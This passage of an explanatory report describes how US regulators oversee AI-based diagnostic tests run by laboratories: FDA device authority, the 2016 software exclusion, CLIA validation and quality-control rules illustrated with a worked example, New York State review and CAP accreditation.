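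The FDA could still act against individual tests while the drafts were pending. In June 2008 LabCorp began selling OvaSure, another blood test for ovarian cancer, which combined six protein measurements. On 29 September the FDA told LabCorp that it was breaking the law by selling the test without permission, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FDA to seller of ovarian-cancer test* (2008). The agency considered OvaSure not to be an LDT because researchers at Yale University, rather than LabCorp, had designed it. LabCorp stopped selling it, according to Medical Device Daily. A laboratory that buys a finished AI model today is in a similar position, although the 2025 ruling is now an obstacle to FDA action.

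### The exclusion for decision-support software

Congress dealt with medical software directly in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Act took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, contains the agency's current interpretation. It is not binding. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

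1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an IVD, or a pattern or signal from another system that collects signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

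Most AI-based tests fail the first condition. The FDA counts pathology images as medical images, and one of its examples of a device is software that counts cells on digital slides to identify patients with low white blood cell counts. The prostate score described earlier would fail for the same reason. The FDA treats genetic sequences, including files that list a patient's variants, as patterns, so it also considers software that recommends treatments from such a file to be a device. A model like Galleri's, which works from sequenced DNA, would probably fail this condition too.

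A model that uses only finished laboratory results is more likely to avoid being treated as a device. The FDA regards a single meaningful result, such as one glucose reading, as medical information, but a continuous stream of readings as a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that software can analyse more than one measured signal and still meet the first condition, because occasional measurements, such as routine vital signs, generally do not form a pattern.

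Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The FDA's enforcement discretion would no longer apply if the software also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, or if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

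A company could therefore meet the first condition by having a laboratory report the protein levels and writing software that takes only the reported numbers. The software would still have to meet the fourth. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, even for proprietary software, but it does not ask for the model's weights. In one of the FDA's examples, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is still a device because doctors do not get enough information about its inputs, whether its validation data were independent, or which variables led to each recommendation. Many AI-based tests would fail the fourth condition for the same reason.

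Software that fails these conditions falls outside the 2016 exclusion, but it is a device only if it also meets the general definition that Jordan interpreted in 2025.

### Kits, collection devices and research-only products

The FDA's authority is clearest over physical products. The table shows what brings each part of a test under FDA authority and how companies can avoid it.

| Part of the test | What triggers the device rules | How a company can avoid the trigger |
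|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software | Supplying it to laboratories, unless the 2016 exclusion applies | Run it in the company's own certified laboratory and sell reports |
| Complete test kit | Distributing it to other laboratories or to clinics | Have customers send their samples to one laboratory |
| Sample-collection kit | Supplying it for use in diagnosis | Use a kit the FDA has authorised for the purpose, or have a clinic take the sample |
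| Instrument, reagent or software labelled for research use only | Marketing or supporting it in ways that show it is meant for patients | Sell it for real research, and leave clinical laboratories to validate any other use themselves |

Not every product that comes under the device rules needs premarket review, since the FDA exempts many low-risk devices.

Collection kits matter mainly for blood and saliva tests that companies sell by post. In February 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *ProDx Health* (2026), to a company that supplied kits for people to collect their own samples and post them to laboratories for HIV testing. The agency objected that it had seen no evidence that users could collect the samples properly or that the samples would survive shipping. The letter addressed only the kits. The FDA sent similar letters to three other companies, according to Mondaq's *Self-Collection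 Kits in the Crosshairs* (2026). A company that used AI to score blood collected at home could face the same objection without the FDA looking at its model. A company that scores biopsy slides usually would not face it, because a hospital collects the tissue.

The rules on research-only products are more relevant to AI. Manufacturers can avoid most device rules by labelling equipment, reagents and software "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures", but the label has to match what the seller intends. In its 2013 guidance, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only*, the FDA said it would judge intent from all the circumstances of the sale. Evidence of clinical intent includes claims about diagnostic performance, suggestions that a laboratory could validate the product and offer it as an LDT, and routine sales calls to laboratories that do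 no research. Asking customers to certify that they will use the product only for research is not a complete defence.

Helping a laboratory validate a clinical test also counts as evidence that the seller's research label was false. This gives AI vendors a reason to stay silent, which is probably worse for patients because the vendor usually knows best where its model fails. The guidance contains very little about software, and Arnold & Porter point out that it predates the use of algorithms as an essential part of complex tests.

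The FDA does enforce these rules, though not often. In 2024 it warned Agena Bioscience over a colon panel that the company had labelled for research but appeared to market for clinical use, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported. This was the first warning letter to the maker of a research-only product in more than five years, according to the National Law Review's *What to Watch* (2025). The next, the FDA's *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025), went to a German maker of saliva tests for the hormone cortisol. The company had letters from customers certifying that they would use one version only for research. The FDA rejected this defence after concluding from the customers' websites that they were clinical laboratories. The warning is dated 31 March 2025, the day Judge Jordan ruled against the FDA in Texas.

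### Whether a model inside a laboratory is a device

It is still unclear whether the FDA can regulate a model that a laboratory trains and runs itself. On one reading of the 2025 decision, the model is part of the service, so the FDA has no more authority over it than over a pathologist's method of grading tumours.

The other reading is that diagnostic software is a device wherever it runs. Jordan himself accepted that the equipment laboratories use consists of devices, and a microscope is still a device when a pathologist uses it to provide a service. But the laboratory bought the microscope, and the manufacturer had to satisfy the FDA. When a laboratory develops its own model, there is no separate manufacturer to do so.

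The 2016 Act further supports the reading that software can be a device. Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device but did not exclude software that analyses images or IVD signals. It would have had little reason to draw that distinction if it thought software could never be a device because it is intangible. This is a good answer to the argument that a model is only a file of numbers, but a weaker one to the argument about services, because the Act does not directly address software that a laboratory writes and never supplies to anyone. The FDA's 2026 examples don't resolve this either, since they describe what the software does and not who runs it.

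A laboratory might also argue that it has nothing to submit even if its model is a device. The duty to file a 510(k) applies to a company about to put a device into commercial distribution, and a laboratory that keeps its model in-house never distributes it. The FDA could reply by relying on the class III default instead, as it did in the OvaCheck case. It has not tested this reply in court against a laboratory's own software, and Jordan's view that laboratories do not "manufacture" tests would make it harder for the agency to win.

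The service reading seems stronger for a model that one laboratory builds and runs, at least before a judge who agrees with Jordan. The device reading seems clearly stronger for software that a vendor supplies to other laboratories. It is harder to classify a model that a company keeps on its own servers while returning scores to laboratories that handle the samples, much as Correlogic planned to do, or one that a company trains at one of its laboratories and copies to five others. MedTech Dive reported after the ruling that it was still unclear what counts as a single laboratory when a corporation has several sites, and how the FDA would approach software used with LDTs.

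Since the ruling, the FDA is not publicly known to have acted against a laboratory over an algorithm that the laboratory built and ran itself. The agency may have raised the issue privately, but its public warnings over research-only products and HIV collection kits concerned products that companies shipped to customers. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FDA may be wary of another lawsuit and expects it to focus on components that are plainly devices and on tests that could lead doctors to misdiagnose or miss a life-threatening condition. An AI cancer test could fall into the second group, so a laboratory that runs one cannot be sure that the FDA won't act against it.

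## What federal laboratory certification checks in an AI model

An AI-based test that does not go through FDA review must still be run by a laboratory with a federal certificate under CLIA. The certificate covers the laboratory as a whole, including its staff, records and how it checks its own work. Inspectors look at an AI model only as one part of a test, and the laboratory mostly decides how well the model must perform.

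The detailed requirements are in Part 493 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their basic structure dates from 1992, and most of the rules on validation and quality control date from 2003 (*Part 493—Laboratory Requirements*, in eCFR, the government's online edition).

### The certificate

A company that wants to open a laboratory sends CMS a list of its tests, its methods, its yearly test volume and the qualifications of its staff. It pays a fee, agrees to a few conditions and receives a registration certificate. It can then start testing patients before its first inspection. The certificate lasts until that inspection or for two years, whichever is shorter, although CMS can reissue it if the inspection is late. A laboratory that passes receives a certificate of compliance, which lasts up to two years. A laboratory can instead get its certificate through a private accrediting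 body.

CLIA also grades tests by complexity. Each test gets 1 to 3 points on each of seven criteria, such as the training staff need and the judgement involved in interpreting the result, and a total above 12 makes it a high-complexity test. An AI-based LDT rarely needs a score, because any test missing from the government's published lists counts as high-complexity by default, which brings stricter staffing rules. The scale measures how hard a test is to perform, not how much harm a wrong result could do. A model that scores a slide at the click of a button is easy to run, but a mistake could still put patients through months of needless treatment.

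A laboratory already certified for histopathology, the examination of tissue, does not have to tell CMS before it adds an AI score in that specialty. It must notify CMS within six months after it moves into a new specialty or changes the methodology of an existing test.

### The laboratory director

The director of a high-complexity laboratory is usually a pathologist, another doctor with experience directing such testing, or a board-certified scientist with a doctorate. None of these qualifications requires training in statistics or machine learning. One person may direct up to five laboratories and must visit each at least twice a year.

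The director is responsible for nearly everything the laboratory does, including validation, quality control and staff competence. The director must also ensure that test methods have the "capability of providing the quality of results required for patient care". This duty is probably the closest CLIA comes to requiring clinical validity, and a strict director could cite it to reject a model with no outcome data. But the regulations do not say what evidence would be enough, and the director often works for the company that wants to sell the test.

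### Validation before the first patient

A laboratory that runs an FDA-cleared test without changing it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range, and that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that uses its own test has no such figures to match, so under 42 CFR 493.1253(b)(2) it must establish the test's performance itself before reporting any patient's result. The rule lists seven performance characteristics that the laboratory must establish "as applicable".

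| Characteristic | Blood glucose test | Model that scores tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings agree with a reference method | Scores agree with pathologists' diagnoses or with patients' later history |
| Precision | The same sample gives nearly the same reading each time | The same tissue gets nearly the same score after a new stain or scan |
| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount of glucose the test can detect | Perhaps the smallest area of tumour the model can recognise |
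| Analytical specificity | Other substances in the blood do not change the reading | Ink marks, tissue folds and blur do not change the score |
| Reportable range | The concentrations over which readings are accurate | No clear equivalent, since every score is between 0 and 1 |
| Reference interval | The values expected in healthy people | No clear equivalent if every patient tested has cancer |
| Anything else the test requires | How long a sample stays usable, for example | Accuracy for each scanner, hospital or group of patients, for example |

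Accuracy is the most important of these for an AI model, but the rule does not specify what the laboratory should compare the model with. For a model that detects cancer, the laboratory can use the diagnoses of a panel of pathologists. Checking a prognostic score requires patients whose outcomes are known, often years after their biopsies. A laboratory that licenses a prognostic model might instead check that its scores match the developer's scores for the same slides. A match would show that the laboratory had installed the software properly, but the scores could still be wrong.

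Precision is easier to measure, as long as the laboratory repeats the cutting, staining and scanning of the tissue, which cause the variation. A locked model normally gives the same score every time it analyses the same image file, so rerunning the file shows very little about precision.

Analytical sensitivity means the smallest amount a test can detect, which is different from the sensitivity described earlier. It makes more sense for a blood test that looks for traces of tumour DNA than for a model that grades the whole appearance of a tumour.

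Analytical specificity is hard to check in a trained model because the model may not have a known target, as a glucose test does. Chemists can list the substances that might be mistaken for glucose and test each one. A model can respond to any feature of an image, including features that nobody has noticed and that a laboratory therefore can't test for. In the OvaCheck research, the software may have separated cancer samples from healthy ones by differences in how the researchers had processed them.

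The reportable range is meant to stop laboratories from reporting values they have not shown to be accurate. If a patient's glucose is above the range, the laboratory has to take corrective action. A model's score that is always between 0 and 1 can never trigger this safeguard. A more useful limit for a model would cover its inputs, such as the organs, stains and scanners for which the laboratory has evidence. Without such a check, a model may return a normal-looking score for a slide from the wrong organ.

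The reference interval is the range expected in a chosen population, such as the middle 95% of healthy people. The men who take the prostate test described earlier all have cancer, so their doctors would learn little from a healthy range. The high-risk threshold of 0.5 matters more, but the rule does not name thresholds among its seven characteristics. The laboratory's procedure manual must explain how staff interpret results, so it should include the threshold, but the laboratory does not have to show that 0.5 is a better choice than 0.4.

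The rule also sets no minimum number of samples or level of accuracy. The laboratory chooses its own performance standards, tests the model against them and keeps the records.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests a model that detects cancer from blood, using 100 stored samples from people with cancer and 100 from healthy people. The model classifies 90 samples in each group correctly, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

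The true sensitivity could be higher or lower, because another 100 cancer samples might have given a different count. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity (0.9), n is the number of cancer samples (100) and z is 1.96. The interval is about 83% to 94%. If the laboratory had correctly identified 18 of 20 cancer samples, the interval would have been 70% to 97%. With 900 of 1,000, it would have been 88% to 92%. The regulation does not rule out any of these sample sizes.

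The interval accounts only for chance. It would be misleading if the stored samples came mostly from patients with large, advanced tumours, or if the laboratory had stored the cancer and healthy samples differently.

The laboratory then sells the test for screening in a population where 1% of people have the cancer. Among 10,000 people, the model correctly flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results, or about 8%, are true. In the validation study, 90% of positive results were true, but only because the laboratory had taken half of its samples from people with cancer. In screening, the share of positive results that are true would be about 5% if the true sensitivity and specificity were both at the bottom of their confidence intervals, and about 15% if both were at the top.

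An inspector checking the laboratory against 493.1253 would ask for the validation records, which should include the two counts of 90 and the standard the laboratory set for itself. The rule does not require a confidence interval, a record of where the samples came from, an estimate of how common the cancer is among the people who will take the test, or the 8%. The director must ensure that reports include the information needed to interpret a result, and one could argue that this covers the 8%, but the regulations do not mention it. Because inspectors can demand any record they need to judge compliance, an inspector might ask how many positive results are true, but a laboratory that did not know would not be breaking the validation rule.

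### Quality control and proficiency testing

Each day it tests patients, a laboratory must also test control materials with known results. A test that gives a number generally needs two controls at different levels, and a yes-or-no test needs one positive and one negative. The laboratory cannot report patients' results until the control results fall within its limits. For the prostate test, it could keep one high-scoring slide and one low-scoring slide and scan both every morning. It would have to rescan the slides each time because reusing the previous day's image files would not reveal a fault in the scanner.

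Controls are good at catching sudden failures, such as a broken lamp, but they cannot detect a change in the patients. The most useful requirement for detecting such a change is in 493.1281, which requires a laboratory to have a system for identifying results that look inconsistent with the patient's age, sex or diagnosis, or with the usual distribution of results. If the share of men with high-risk scores rose from 30% to 45% in a month, the laboratory would have a reason to investigate performance drift. But a model can become less accurate while the share of high-risk results stays the same, and the laboratory could detect that only by comparing results with patients' outcomes.

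In proficiency testing, an approved outside organisation sends samples to many laboratories and grades their results. CLIA requires this only for tests on a federal list. A 2022 rule added 29 analytes (substances that laboratories measure) to the list and deleted five, according to CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024). In pathology, the requirement covers only Pap smears and similar gynaecological samples. For any test not on the list, such as an AI score for a prostate biopsy, the laboratory itself must verify accuracy at least twice a year, and the regulations do not specify a method or a number of samples.

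Outside grading would be hard to arrange for many AI-based tests anyway. Proficiency programmes often determine the correct answer from other laboratories' results, and a company's private model may run in only one laboratory.

CLIA is much stricter about people who read Pap smears. No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Before the laboratory reports results, a qualified person must recheck at least 10% of the cases that technologists read as negative. When the laboratory finds cancer or serious precancerous changes, it must compare the finding with the patient's biopsy report, if available, and recheck her negative slides from the previous five years. These reviews make laboratories look for cases they missed, which is the kind of evidence most needed to judge an AI score. The histopathology rules have no similar requirement for a score from a prostate biopsy.

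### When the model or the scanner changes

If the laboratory retrains its prostate model on another 5,000 slides, the weights change, so any patient's score could change too. Section 493.1253(b)(2) applies to a laboratory that modifies an FDA-cleared test or "introduces" one of its own. It does not explicitly cover changes to an in-house test already in use. The sensible reading is that a retrained model needs validation before use, and inspectors generally expect this of any modified procedure. The director decides how much validation is enough and must approve and sign the new procedure. The laboratory must also tell its clients about changes that affect results or their interpretation. CLIA does not require anyone outside the laboratory to approve the new version.

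These rules suit locked models. If a model updated itself after every patient, the laboratory would in effect be testing each new patient with an unvalidated version.

If a retrained model would have put some past patients in a different risk category, the laboratory may have to decide whether their original results were errors. CLIA requires it to tell doctors promptly about errors it detects and to issue corrected reports, but the regulations do not address whether an old score counts as an error because a better model would give a different one. The laboratory must keep histopathology slides for 10 years, so it could often rescore them, but it does not have to. The retention rule covers slides, tissue blocks, procedures and test records but does not mention model weights. A laboratory that deleted the old weights could no longer reproduce its earlier scores.

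The rules are more specific about equipment. After replacing a critical part that may affect the test, a laboratory must run its controls before it resumes testing patients. It may also have to verify its calibration with materials of known concentration at the low end, middle and high end of the range. However, no slide has a known true score that could serve this purpose. If the laboratory uses its old scanner alongside a new one, it must compare their results twice a year.

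A small change could still go undetected. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a new scanner adds 0.03 to every score. The control slides would then score 0.13 and 0.93 instead of 0.10 and 0.90, and both scores may be within the laboratory's limits. But every man who would have scored between 0.47 and 0.50 would now be above the threshold, so his doctor may recommend hormone therapy. The laboratory could catch this by running a large set of slides with scores near 0.5 through both scanners before switching, though the regulations let the laboratory decide whether to do so.

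### The inspection

CMS, often through a state agency, inspects laboratories about every two years, and it can inspect them more often or in response to a complaint. Inspectors can copy any records they need, interview staff, watch them work and have them test samples. If CMS finds serious violations, it can fine the laboratory, monitor it on site, or suspend or revoke its certificate, which also ends its Medicare payments. It can also go to court to stop testing that it considers a significant danger to public health. But CMS can generally use these powers only against violations of the CLIA rules, and a mediocre but properly documented model may not violate any.

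In the December 2024 revision of the manual that inspectors follow, CMS added questions about cybersecurity and about whether laboratories use the newer kidney-function equation that does not adjust for race. The memo announcing the revision does not mention AI. The kidney equation is public, so an inspector can quickly see whether a laboratory uses the right version. For a company's private model, an inspector can confirm that the validation file exists, that the right people have signed it and that the results meet the laboratory's own standard.

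### What CLIA does not require

Four protections that a patient might expect are missing from the regulations.

- A laboratory does not have to show that a test is clinically valid. It could meet the listed requirements with a score that is perfectly repeatable and has no relation to the patient's future, unless the director or an inspector relied on the general duty about patient care.
- It does not need approval for an individual test before selling it.
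- It does not have to publish its validation results. Clients can ask for them, so a doctor who orders the test can find out its performance figures, but researchers and patients have no such right under CLIA. The government does publish an annual list of laboratories it has sanctioned.
- It does not have to tell CMS when a wrong result harms a patient. It must record complaints, investigate them when appropriate and correct faulty reports, and all of this can stay between the laboratory and the doctor.

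### The 2026 request for information

On 16 July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the public how to update the CLIA regulations. The request (CMS-3485-NC) does not propose any rules. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) says the request is meant to help CMS decide what updates, if any, are necessary. The comment period closed on 14 September, and new requirements would normally need a formal proposal and another round of comments.

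Summaries of the request cite different pages of the Federal Register. Discoveries in Health Policy cites volume 91, page 43586, while *The Future of Lab Compliance* (Lippiello and Maitland, 2026) cites page 32097. Page 43586 is more likely to be right, because *Tying Together* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) also places the AI questions on page 43588, two pages into a six-page document.

Those questions fall under "postanalytic" interpretation. CLIA divides testing into a preanalytic phase, when staff collect and prepare the sample, an analytic phase, when they test it, and a postanalytic phase, when they report the result. The rules on validation and daily controls apply to the analytic phase, while the postanalytic rules are mostly about sending a correct report to the right person. A laboratory could therefore argue that a model that only interprets a finished image does not need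 validation under 493.1253.

The argument is weak for the prostate test because the score is the test's result. CLIA's definition of a "test system" includes the equipment and instructions needed to generate results, though it does not mention software.

CMS and CDC asked how laboratories use software, including AI, to interpret tissue slides, DNA sequences, genetic tests for drug response and tests for matching transplants. They also asked how laboratories check the software, image quality, computers and monitors, and whether the rules should cover cloud computing and AI. Innolitics notes that these questions go further than many validation reports on AI models, which rest on the assumption that someone else controls image quality. An error like the 0.03 that the hypothetical scanner added to every score would not show up in those reports.

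The agencies also asked about tests that the FDA has not cleared. They asked what difficulties laboratories have in setting performance standards for newer methods, including tests that read chemical marks on DNA, as Galleri does. They also asked whether such tests need performance characteristics, such as clinical validity, that the current rules do not clearly cover. Discoveries in Health Policy warns against reading this as a plan to require clinical validity. The question does suggest that CMS considers it unclear whether the current rules cover clinical validity. Lippiello and Maitland think that more prescriptive validation requirements may follow.

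### Whether data-only facilities need a certificate

The request also covered data-only facilities, which interpret images or genetic data without handling the specimen. Whether they need a CLIA certificate is unsettled.

The case for requiring a CLIA certificate is that the law defines a laboratory by what it does, which is to examine material from the human body to provide information for diagnosis or treatment. A company that turns a biopsy image into a risk score is arguably doing the most important part of that examination, and the definition does not require the tissue to be in the company's building.

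An image file, however, is not literally material from the human body, nor is it the shared specimen in CLIA's definition of distributive testing. The rule that a laboratory may refer specimens only to another certified laboratory also does not mention data.

CMS took the second view in payment proposals published the same month. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that CMS did not consider computational pathology a clinical laboratory service, because a CLIA laboratory does not have to perform the analyses. It also notes that companies applying for a billing code for the same kind of test may have to supply CLIA certificates. CMS was therefore proposing to pay for data-only companies' work on the assumption that they fall outside CLIA, while asking the public whether they belong under it.

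If these companies do not need certificates, the hospital laboratory that sends the image and reports the score would probably remain responsible for validating it. The hospital would struggle to do this well because it cannot inspect the model's weights and may not know when the company retrains the model. A company that says it is not a laboratory would also look more like a software manufacturer, and might lose its best argument against FDA review. The FDA defines an LDT as a test from a certified laboratory, and the 2025 ruling protected the services of laboratory professionals.

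If these companies do need certificates, each would have to appoint a qualified director, validate its model and accept inspections, but it would still set its own accuracy standard. For now, a company can avoid most of the uncertainty by having hospitals mail it the glass slides and scanning them in its own certified laboratory.

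## Review by New York State and by private accreditors

New York State requires a review of LDTs used on samples from its residents, so many LDTs sold nationwide go through one government review of the test itself. The state has reviewed LDTs since 1991. The Wadsworth Center, the state laboratory that runs the programme, describes the programme as the only US regulator that formally reviews LDTs. Private accrediting bodies inspect many laboratories but do not approve individual tests.

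### Who needs New York's approval

A laboratory needs a state permit if it is in New York or tests samples collected there, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program Guide* (2025). Doctors who test only their own patients are exempt. The state's programme oversees more than 1,000 laboratories and blood banks. Unlike CMS, New York inspects a laboratory before allowing it to test patients' samples. CMS considers the state's rules at least as strict as CLIA's, so since 1995 a New York laboratory's state permit has also met the federal requirement. A laboratory outside the state that tests New York samples needs both a state permit and a CLIA certificate.

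Permit holders must submit each LDT they want to use on New York samples, unless the FDA has already cleared or approved it. The New York State Department of Health's *CLEP Releases LDT Review Data* reports 2,665 submissions for 2018 to 2020, 77% of them from outside New York.

A California company that wants customers nationwide therefore has to get New York's approval or turn away samples from the state. Few companies would want to run a separate version of a test for one state, so corrections that New York's reviewers demand probably help patients elsewhere too. The FDA trusted these reviews enough that its 2024 rule would have exempted New York-approved tests from premarket review.

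### Risk tiers and conditional approval

New York reviews only some tests before patients receive them. Under the New York State Department of Health's *Tiered Evaluation of Laboratory Developed Tests Policy* (2023), state scientists first sort tests by the laboratory's experience with the method, how much the result matters to a medical decision, and how much harm a wrong result could do.

| Tier | Main kinds of test | When the laboratory can start | State review of the evidence |
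|---|---|---|---|
| High | The method is new to the laboratory and a wrong result could cause serious harm, or the laboratory lacks the right permit | After full approval | Always, before use |
| Moderate | The method is well established but a wrong result could cause serious harm, or the method is new and little depends on it | On conditional approval, when the state assigns the tier | Later, or possibly never |
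| Low | The method is well established and little depends on the result | When the state assigns the tier | Normally none |

There are separate categories for tests used only in clinical trials and for wellness tests that make no medical claims.

New York would classify an AI-based cancer test from a new company as high-risk, because it puts nearly all tests from laboratories without the right permit in that tier. An experienced laboratory might face less scrutiny. The state considers a method well established if the laboratory has a good record with similar technology and either the FDA or New York has approved the method before, or several peer-reviewed papers have shown that it makes a meaningful clinical difference.

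Suppose a company has approval for a test that detects one cancer from DNA in blood, and it trains a new model to detect another cancer from the same kind of data. The policy doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a new method. If it doesn't, the test is moderate-risk even if a wrong result could be fatal, and the company can sell it in New York before the state reviews the evidence. The state may put off that review indefinitely if the method is well established, if the result is not critical to a decision, or if an error would do little harm. Every moderate-risk test meets at least one of these conditions under the state's definitions.

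A laboratory can also apply for an exemption covering one method and type of sample once it has full approval for a representative set of similar tests. It must still tell the state about each new test under the exemption and wait for confirmation, but it does not have to send the full validation file.

The state usually assigns a tier within three to six weeks of receiving a complete submission. It gives no timetable for high-risk reviews, although it puts them first in the queue. Laboratories have 60 business days to answer reviewers' questions and can ask for more time. Reviewers requested more information at least once for 54% of the tests approved by September 2021, and three or more times for 7%. These figures cover only approved tests, so they don't show how often the state rejects a test or how often a laboratory gives up.

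### What the state asks about a model

The New York State Department of Health's *General Assay Approval* (2026) is the standard list of documents for a full submission. Its categories do not include oncology, so the questions for a cancer test may differ somewhat.

The state requires much more evidence of clinical validity than CLIA does. A laboratory must explain how it determined which patients had the disease, how it kept that information from staff during testing, and how it resolved unclear results. It must also explain its choice of threshold and submit raw data. If a test combines several measurements into a risk score, the laboratory must show that both the score and each measurement are accurate and reproducible.

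For the hypothetical cancer blood test described earlier, a New York reviewer would see where the samples came from and could ask how common the cancer is among the people who would take it. The answer would show that most positive screening results would be false. The checklist sets no minimum accuracy or number of samples, but someone outside the company decides whether the evidence is good enough. The checklist does not require proof of clinical utility.

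All algorithms must be locked, and the state will not consider one that changes during use. If the laboratory developed the algorithm itself, it must also describe:

- the data used for training and validation, including the number of samples, the rules for including patients, and relevant characteristics such as age and ethnicity
- how it chose the model's variables and calculated how many samples it needed
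- the controls that monitor the model's output, and what prevents anyone from revising the model during use
- the information it gives doctors so that they can make an independent decision about the result, including key variables and error rates.

Asking where the data came from could have exposed the kind of problem that outsiders found in the OvaCheck research. But the state's questions suit simple models better than complex ones. Its examples are decision trees and logistic regression, whose variables a laboratory can list more easily than those of a model trained on raw images.

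The detailed questions also apply only to algorithms developed in-house. A laboratory that licenses a model could apparently skip them, although it would still have to validate the whole test and a reviewer could ask for more. This gap is odd because a laboratory usually knows less about a vendor's training data than about its own.

After approval, a laboratory generally needs the state's permission for any change to the test's intended use or procedure, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Frequently Asked Questions about LDTs*. The FAQ does not mention retraining. Since the state approves a locked model, the rule most naturally means that a retrained one needs a new submission, though a laboratory might argue that the procedure has not changed because its staff still follow the same steps. The state reviews software only as part of a particular test, so a laboratory cannot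 get a model approved once and then reuse it in other tests without further review.

### Models that analyse slides

The prostate test described earlier may avoid this review. A blog post, *CLEP NYS and WSI AI* (2025), quotes the state's decision that laboratories need not submit digital imaging of pathology slides as an LDT, even if they then use AI on the images. A licensed pathologist must still examine and report every tissue case.

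New York adopted a standard for digital slides in February 2026, but it mostly covers image quality. A laboratory must show that the image includes all the tissue visible on the glass, and its director must approve the validation. Guidance attached to the standard includes a warning that AI used to help a pathologist make a diagnosis "may require approval" from the FDA. According to the New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Pathology Standards* (2026), one commenter asked the state to delete this warning during the comment period, which ended in January 2025, because the pending lawsuits might show that the FDA had no such authority. The state kept the warning. The standard took effect more than ten months after the FDA lost in court, so New York is leaving the question of approval to an agency that may not be able to act on it.

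The pathologist's signature is a reasonable safeguard when software marks a suspicious area, because the pathologist can look at the same area and disagree, but it is a poor safeguard for a prognostic score, which the pathologist cannot check by eye. If the exemption covers such scores, a company that predicts a cancer's return from blood may have to wait for New York's approval, while one that predicts it from a slide can start when its laboratory director signs.

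### What happens outside New York, and what the public can see

A company can also sell a test in the rest of the country without New York's approval, and national laboratories do so openly. ARUP Laboratories, for instance, has a lookup tool that marks some of its tests "Not NY DOH Approved" (*NY Approved Tests Help*). A New York patient can sometimes get an unapproved test through a single-use permit. Versiti, a Milwaukee laboratory, told customers in its *NYSDOH Testing Requirements* (2026) to notify it before shipping a sample for such a test, so that it could apply for a permit.

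The state has a public search tool for approved LDTs, but it does not publish summaries of the evidence, as the FDA does for many devices. The Department of Health warns users that it has not reviewed tests with conditional approval. A doctor who missed the warning could easily take "conditionally approved" to mean that the state had reviewed the test and found only minor problems.

Anyone can request a laboratory's submission under the state's freedom of information law. The laboratory can try to block release by presenting evidence that the documents contain trade secrets, according to the New York State Department of Health. A company with a private AI model would most want to withhold the training data and method, which are also what an outside researcher would most need.

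### Accreditation by the College of American Pathologists

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is a professional society that also inspects laboratories and accredits more than 8,300 of them. CMS allows approved private bodies to inspect laboratories if their standards are at least as strict as CLIA's, and a CAP inspection normally replaces the federal one. Karcher (2024) told Congress on CAP's behalf that its inspectors are teams of practising laboratory professionals. They know how a laboratory can go wrong, but probably few of them could judge whether a model's training data were adequate.

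CAP inspects against checklists that accredited laboratories must follow. It updated them for digital pathology in the 2025 edition, released that December. Newitt reports in the college's magazine, *CAP Today*, that the people revising the checklists wanted them to cover current AI and incorporate new developments quickly.

Two of the requirements matter most for models that analyse slides. *Revisited* (2026), a blog post whose summary ChatGPT largely wrote, identifies them as GEN.50630 and GEN.52860. GEN.50630 requires a laboratory to validate or verify a digital pathology system before using it for diagnosis, and the director or a qualified deputy must approve the work. GEN.52860 requires the laboratory to include digital pathology in its quality-management system. Inspectors can look at how often scans fail and how the laboratory handles disagreements between digital and other diagnoses.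 A rising failure rate would reveal a faulty scanner, but a model could become less accurate without more scans failing.

For models that work on other data, laboratories mostly rely on the general requirements of the College of American Pathologists (CAP) for validating a test. Newitt (2024) describes an article by Larissa Furtado and colleagues that applied some of these requirements to machine-learning cancer tests, such as one that classifies brain tumours by chemical marks on their DNA. In *The role of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML)* (2024), CAP told a federal advisory committee that AI brings "a fundamentally new kind of data analysis" into healthcare. Requirements written for chemical tests are unlikely to cover everything that can go wrong with AI.

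The more specific material on AI from the College of American Pathologists (CAP) is advice, and a laboratory would not lose its accreditation merely for ignoring it. CAP's *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology* says that laboratories may use a system that lacks FDA approval if they validate it adequately. It recommends disclosing the system's use in the patient's report, where the doctor could see it. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) proposed more detailed recommendations for evaluating machine learning in pathology because no formal guidelines existed. CAP also wrote to the FDA that laboratories should have performance measures and corrective procedures for drift, but the letter does not bind laboratories.

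External proficiency testing for AI outputs seems to be at an early stage at best. In 2025 ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, was still calling for a programme in which laboratories would analyse blinded samples and a third party would grade the results. ADLM thought this would be especially useful where checking a model against patients' outcomes is too expensive. To test a prognostic score, though, the organisers would still need samples from patients whose outcomes they already knew.

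### How the three checks compare

The table compares the two systems with CLIA's minimum requirements. New York's column describes tests that laboratories must submit, and these tests may not include models that analyse slides.

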